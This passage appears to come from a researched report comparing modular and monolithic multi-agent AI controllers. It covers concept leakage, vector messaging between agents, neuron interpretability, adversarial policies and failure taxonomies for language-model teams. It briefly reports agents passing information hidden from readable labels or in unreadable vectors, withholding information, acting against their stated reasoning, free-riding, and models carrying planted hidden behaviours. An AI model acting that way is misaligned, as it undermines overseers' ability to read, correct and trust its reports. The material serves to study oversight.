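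A readable log therefore narrows the search for the step that caused a failure, but trained readers still disagreed about that step in a quarter of cases. Even when all three agreed, they could be wrong, for instance if they chose the most obvious mistake and missed an earlier one that caused it. An engineer could check their answer by correcting the suspect message and rerunning the job from that point. Some reruns should leave the message unchanged for comparison, because a language model may succeed on a second attempt by luck.

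Few researchers measure the effect of a single message in this way. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) classified 84 works on training language-model teams and related topics. Only two attached a training signal to individual messages, and only one of those estimated what difference a message had made. The collection was selective, so the count is a rough guide to the field.

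### When a label no longer describes its message

After joint training, the "set" skill in drone volleyball sometimes sent the ball over the net. Joint training can also cause leakage, in which a message channel labelled with one concept carries information that the concept does not contain.

In the earlier example of two blocked lanes, one lane would clear in 1 step and the other, which had a broken robot in it, in 19. Suppose the traffic module reports the probability that each lane is blocked, and engineers train it together with the planner. The module might learn to report 0.90 for the first lane and 0.99 for the second. The planner could learn to use the difference, and deliveries would rise. But an engineer would read both messages as "almost certainly blocked". If the engineer then corrected 0.90 to 1, because the lane really was blocked, the planner would avoid the better lane.

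Researchers study leakage in concept bottleneck models, which are like a controller with just two modules. The first, g, predicts named concepts from an input x, and the second, f, predicts the answer from those concepts:

ŷ = f(g(x)).

In a bird-identification task, for example, the concepts might include black wings, and the answer would be the species. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, describe three ways to train the two modules. In independent training, g learns from labelled concepts, while f learns from the true concepts. In sequential training, f learns from the predictions of the finished g. Joint training adjusts both modules to minimise

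λ · (concept error) + (task error),

where λ sets how much weight the labels get. With λ = 0, this is end-to-end training on the answer alone. Researchers can therefore keep the division into modules and change only how they train it.

For concept i, let c_i be the true value, ĉ_i the value that the first module passes on, and y the right answer. Parisini and colleagues define the leakage about the task as

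max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y)),

where I is mutual information, as before, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the answer. Suppose a robot needs help if it is stuck or its battery is low, and each is true half the time, independently of the other. The uncertainty about whether it needs help is 0.811 bits, and knowing whether it is stuck removes 0.311 bits, or 38 per cent. If the channel labelled "stuck" in fact settles the whole question, it removes 100 per cent, and the leakage score is 0.62. A second score measures how much extra information one concept's channel carries about the other concepts.

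To test the effect of leakage, the researchers replaced the first module's predictions with the true concepts. If the second module relied only on what the labels describe, this should not hurt performance. The table compares pairs of jointly trained models with almost identical accuracy. The last column excludes any loss caused by the second module being too simple for the task.

| Data | Form of the message | λ | Concepts correct | Answers correct | Accuracy lost with true concepts |
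|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial table of numbers | Probability | 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
| Artificial table of numbers | Unbounded score | 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 points |
| Images of flat shapes | Unbounded score | 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 points |
| Images of flat shapes | Unbounded score | 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 13.9 points |
| Images of solid shapes | Probability | 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
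| Images of solid shapes | Probability | 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 67.4 points |

In the last pair, both models identified every concept and answered every question correctly, yet the one with less weight on the labels lost two-thirds of its accuracy when given the true concepts. Checking only the accuracy of the messages would not have revealed this problem, because a prediction counts as correct if it falls on the right side of 0.5, whereas the second module had learned to depend on its exact value.

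Giving the labels more weight reduced leakage but did not eliminate it. Above a λ of about 10, the models often learned the task poorly or leaked more. The researchers found no leakage when they trained the modules independently and passed only 0 or 1 between them. A single binary digit cannot carry finer detail, and the second module had not been trained to use any. That design changes both the training and the form of the message, so it does not show how much separate training contributes alone.

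*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) likewise treats leakage as a defect, because people can no longer read the predicted value as the probability that a concept is present. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, disagrees because real lists of concepts are usually incomplete. A model that must identify reptiles without a concept for scales, for example, needs to get that information some other way. On photographs of birds, models that limited leakage lost more accuracy when the list of concepts was short. Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that some leakage can be compatible with useful corrections, provided the model is trained to answer well when it receives the true concepts.

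This is a good reply for an operator who mainly needs to be able to override the controller. It helps less when someone has to explain an accident from the log, because part of the reason is still missing. The experiments also used tables and images, so they don't show how much information leaks between modules that control a team.

### Text messages and vectors

Some designers give up readable messages so that agents can pass more information. In the path-finding system SILLM, robots exchange lists of 32 numbers. Language models can also share their internal calculations directly, since most of the detail in them is lost when a model chooses a word.

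*Cache-to-Cache* (2025) trains a small network to translate one language model's key-value cache into a form that another can use. It reports accuracy about 3 to 5 per cent higher than with text messages, and responses about twice as fast. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) passes working memory between agents without extra training. It reports accuracy up to 14.6 per cent higher than single models and text-based teams, with 71 to 84 per cent fewer output tokens and answers about four times as fast.

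But when agents exchange vectors instead of text, the log contains arrays of numbers that nobody can read directly, so engineers would need the same auxiliary models and interventions as for a network with no interfaces. These accuracy and speed figures don't measure that loss of readability. An experiment could plant the same fault in a text-based team and a vector-based one, then measure how often engineers find it and how long they take.

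### Concepts and trees that people can correct

Designers can also build a policy around terms that people already use. In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), each policy first predicts concepts supplied by an expert and then acts on them. The expert can inspect the predictions during a run and correct mistakes. The concepts made training more stable and reduced the data needed. Corrections recovered some of the performance lost in moving from simulation to real robots. However, the corrections came from a source that always knew the true values, so a person watching several robots might recover less.

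*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) uses corrections to test whether agents coordinate at all. For example, researchers can overwrite an agent's estimate of its teammate's position and measure the effect on the team. If the result does not change, the agent was probably not using that estimate to coordinate. The method also exposed "lazy agents", which contribute little while their teammates do the work.

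More recent designs let the network discover its own concepts. In *Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026), each agent compresses its history into a few concepts and estimates the value of its moves only from those. A second network has to reconstruct the agent's observation from the concepts, which ties them to the agent's surroundings. The method is competitive with standard ones on StarCraft and on a cooperative food-gathering task.

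But nobody names these concepts in advance, so a person has to work out afterwards what each one represents, and there are no true values to substitute in a test for leakage. The design also represents each concept as a mixture of two learned vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent". Parisini and colleagues found leakage in image models that use the same construction.

A decision tree is easier to follow than a neural network because it is a series of questions, such as "Is the next cell free?", that ends in a move. *MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) trains a tree for each agent to imitate a neural network. The trees coordinated better when the method built them together, accounting for what the other agents' trees would do, than when it built each one alone. A person can check each tree, but predicting the team's behavior still requires following all of them as the agents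 move.

A readable policy does not always help the person who reads it. In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2021), Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues had people work with a simulated robot in Minecraft and showed some of them the robot's decision tree. The explanations helped novices but made experts perform worse, probably because following the display distracted them from the task. The study paired one person with one robot, and a display for a hundred robots would demand far more attention.

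### Understandable neurons in language models

The case for readable interfaces is weaker if people can also understand how a monolithic network works inside. Many researchers had thought this was not possible, because a single neuron often seemed to respond to unrelated things. Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that these researchers had misread much of the evidence. For example, one famous neuron in an image model responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now contends that the neuron detected a V shape common to both.

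Cammarata treats each neuron's positive and negative activity separately and calls each side a pole. He estimates that about 90 per cent of poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job and 7 per cent have two related jobs, while 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. These estimates depend on what counts as one job, and he presents the argument as a working hypothesis.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, provides firmer tests. The researchers used AI agents to write a short description of what each neuron does. Given a description, a judging model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The researchers also switched neurons off and replaced their activity with values predicted from the descriptions, which repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage. The descriptions worked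 best when neurons fired strongly, and some neurons had several unrelated functions.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic examined what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron added the name "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Its effect on the output is easy to describe, but the description alone does not show which of the two the output refers to. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons.

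A second article by the same researchers, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tests neurons on safety work. The neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that other researchers had trained into models, a task close to the test of finding a planted fault. They detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

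There are good reasons to doubt larger claims. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford regards Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons a model must keep for each token to leave its predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent as the models grew, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

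For the model that Tigges and colleagues tested, the number was 320 neurons per layer for each token, apart from one part of the network that they left alone. A message of 200 tokens would involve 64,000 neuron activations per layer, and 50 such messages would involve 3.2 million. The agents in a team are often copies of one model, so one catalogue of neurons could cover all of them, but someone would still have to trace how the activations combined in each copy.

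Even a complete catalogue of what each neuron responds to might not explain a team's failure. The two robots that face one free cell could each have an understandable neuron that responds to "the cell ahead is free", and they would collide because both acted on it. Their decisions cause the collision only in combination, so an engineer has to study both robots and the space between them. Readable modules have the same limitation. The neuron studies also examined image and language models rather than networks that control robot teams.

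None of these studies of legibility changed only whether a controller was modular or monolithic and then measured how well people understood it. The last two pairs in the leakage experiment come closest, but they changed the weight on the labels during joint training instead.

### Unfamiliar partners and compromised teammates

The best-known evidence that end-to-end policies are brittle comes from pairing them with new partners. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, players see one another's cards but not their own, and can give only a few hints. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020), agents trained by self-play scored about 24 of the 25 possible points with copies of themselves, but only about 2.5 with partners from other training runs of the same method.

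The partners were just as skilled, but each run had invented its own meanings for the hints. The fixed roles in the two-door game can cause the same problem. Hu and colleagues changed the training so that each player received a differently shuffled version of the card colours, which stopped agents from relying on arbitrary conventions such as "red means play your newest card". The average score with partners from other runs rose to about 15, while the score with copies stayed close to 24. The network kept the same structure, so most of this brittleness came from how the agents learned to cooperate.

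A teammate that behaves badly can do more damage than one that has been removed. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Jieyu Lin and colleagues altered the observations of a single agent in a StarCraft team so that it chose harmful actions. The team's win rate fell from 98.9 per cent to zero. Because the agent was made to obstruct its team, the result doesn't show how well the team would have coped with an ordinary breakdown.

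Another stress test is to change the size of the team. The path-finding policy with a shared field coped with far more robots than it had trained on, while RAILGUN failed, partly because its inputs went outside their training range. End-to-end training alone therefore does not determine whether a policy can handle a larger team.

### Opponents trained to exploit a policy

Self-play systems can also have weaknesses that ordinary opponents never find. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues froze the policy of a simulated humanoid that had learned to run past a defender, then trained a new defender against it. The new defender won 86 per cent of the games by falling over and moving strangely, without learning to block properly. When the researchers hid the defender's position from the runner, the runner won almost every game, which showed that the defender's movements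 had been confusing it.

The same weakness appeared in much stronger systems. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), by Tony Wang, Gleave and colleagues, describes an opponent that won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, a Go program stronger than any person. The opponent led KataGo to misjudge large circular groups of stones, and skilled human players could learn the method. KataGo combines a network with an explicit search, but this two-part design did not protect it.

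AlphaStar's training league included agents trained to find such weaknesses, but it is hard to find and fix them all this way. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tried to repair Go programs by training them on examples of the attack, by repeatedly training new attackers and defenders, and by replacing the usual convolutional network with a vision transformer. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none withstood newly trained opponents. Switching to a transformer was a rare test of whether architecture affects robustness, though both networks were undivided.

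### Fourteen ways for a language-model team to fail

The most detailed record of failures in modular systems comes from language-model teams. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of seven frameworks for building such teams into 14 modes. The paper's percentages are shares of all the failures identified in 1,642 execution traces.

| Category | Failure mode | Share |
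|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% |
| System design | Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% |
| System design | Repeating steps | 15.7% |
| System design | Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| System design | Not recognising when to stop | 12.4% |
| Between agents | Restarting the conversation | 2.2% |
| Between agents | Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% |
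| Between agents | Drifting from the task | 7.4% |
| Between agents | Withholding information | 0.9% |
| Between agents | Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Between agents | Acting against one's own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| Verification | Ending too early | 6.2% |
| Verification | Missing or incomplete checks | 8.2% |
| Verification | Incorrect checks | 9.1% |

Human annotators reached a kappa of 0.88 after refining the definitions together. A language model labelled the full set of traces, and its agreement with the human annotators was lower, at 0.77. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), which uses a different classification, reported an overlap between people's labels of 0.82 for broad categories and 0.73 for detailed ones, where 1 means identical labels. The table's general pattern is therefore more reliable than its exact percentages.

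Failures in exchanging information seem fairly uncommon. Restarting a conversation, not asking for clarification, withholding information and ignoring input together make up about 12 per cent of failures. Repeating steps, which a single agent can also do, is more common than all four combined. But an annotator can easily miss withheld information, because the trace may not show that any agent needed it. The table also counts how often each failure occurred, regardless of how much harm it did.

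Modular teams can fail without warning. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for language-model teams, found that failed runs often finish without any error signal. When several language models judged the same failed answers, they sometimes disagreed about the cause. An operator who relies on crash reports would miss failures that raise no error, just as they would miss a wrong move that a monolithic network makes with high confidence.

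Some changes to a team's workflow did help. One of the frameworks, ChatDev, imitates a software company, with agents in roles such as programmer and reviewer. Its success rate on a set of about 30 programming tasks was 25.0 per cent. Better role instructions raised this to 34.4 per cent, and a new structure, which sent work back until a senior agent approved it, raised it to 40.6 per cent with the same language model. With so few tasks, the difference between the two improved rates is only about two programs.

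### Faults at the boundaries

Researchers can also create a fault at an interface and follow its effects. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) inserts errors into the messages of otherwise normal agents and compares three structures. In a chain, each agent passes its work to the next. In a flat team, agents discuss the work as equals. In a hierarchy, one agent directs two others, which can also talk to each other. The errors reduced the hierarchy's performance by 5.5 per cent, compared with 10.5 and 23.7 per cent for the other two structures. The hierarchy probably did better because its director received more than one version of the work and could compare them. That advantage might disappear if the director made the mistake.

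*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives examples of how each structure can fail in its own way when a team estimates probabilities. In a sequential pipeline, the later agents did not check whether the earlier ones had found real evidence, and the team gave a confident answer based on very little. In a team whose members criticised one another's work, a correct minority gave in to the majority. A team that looked for consensus settled near the midpoint. These are single cases, so they show that the failures can happen but not how often.

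*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reaches a similar conclusion from a larger analysis. Better evidence reduced failures, while changes to a team's structure mainly affected how it failed. Often the worst problem was that agents did not change their answer after receiving a correction. Another round of discussion does little for such a team unless someone checks the evidence.

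Testing each module separately cannot rule out such failures. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out that accidents can arise from interactions between controllers even when every component works as designed. The distance-minimising planner that crowded the short aisle is a milder case. To find such problems, engineers need to test the complete system, whether or not it is modular.

None of these stress tests exposed a modular controller and a monolithic network, with the same training, to the same fault. The experiment with faulty messages changed only the structure, but all three of its structures were modular. The new workflow for ChatDev still used a team of agents, and the vision transformer for Go was still a monolithic network.
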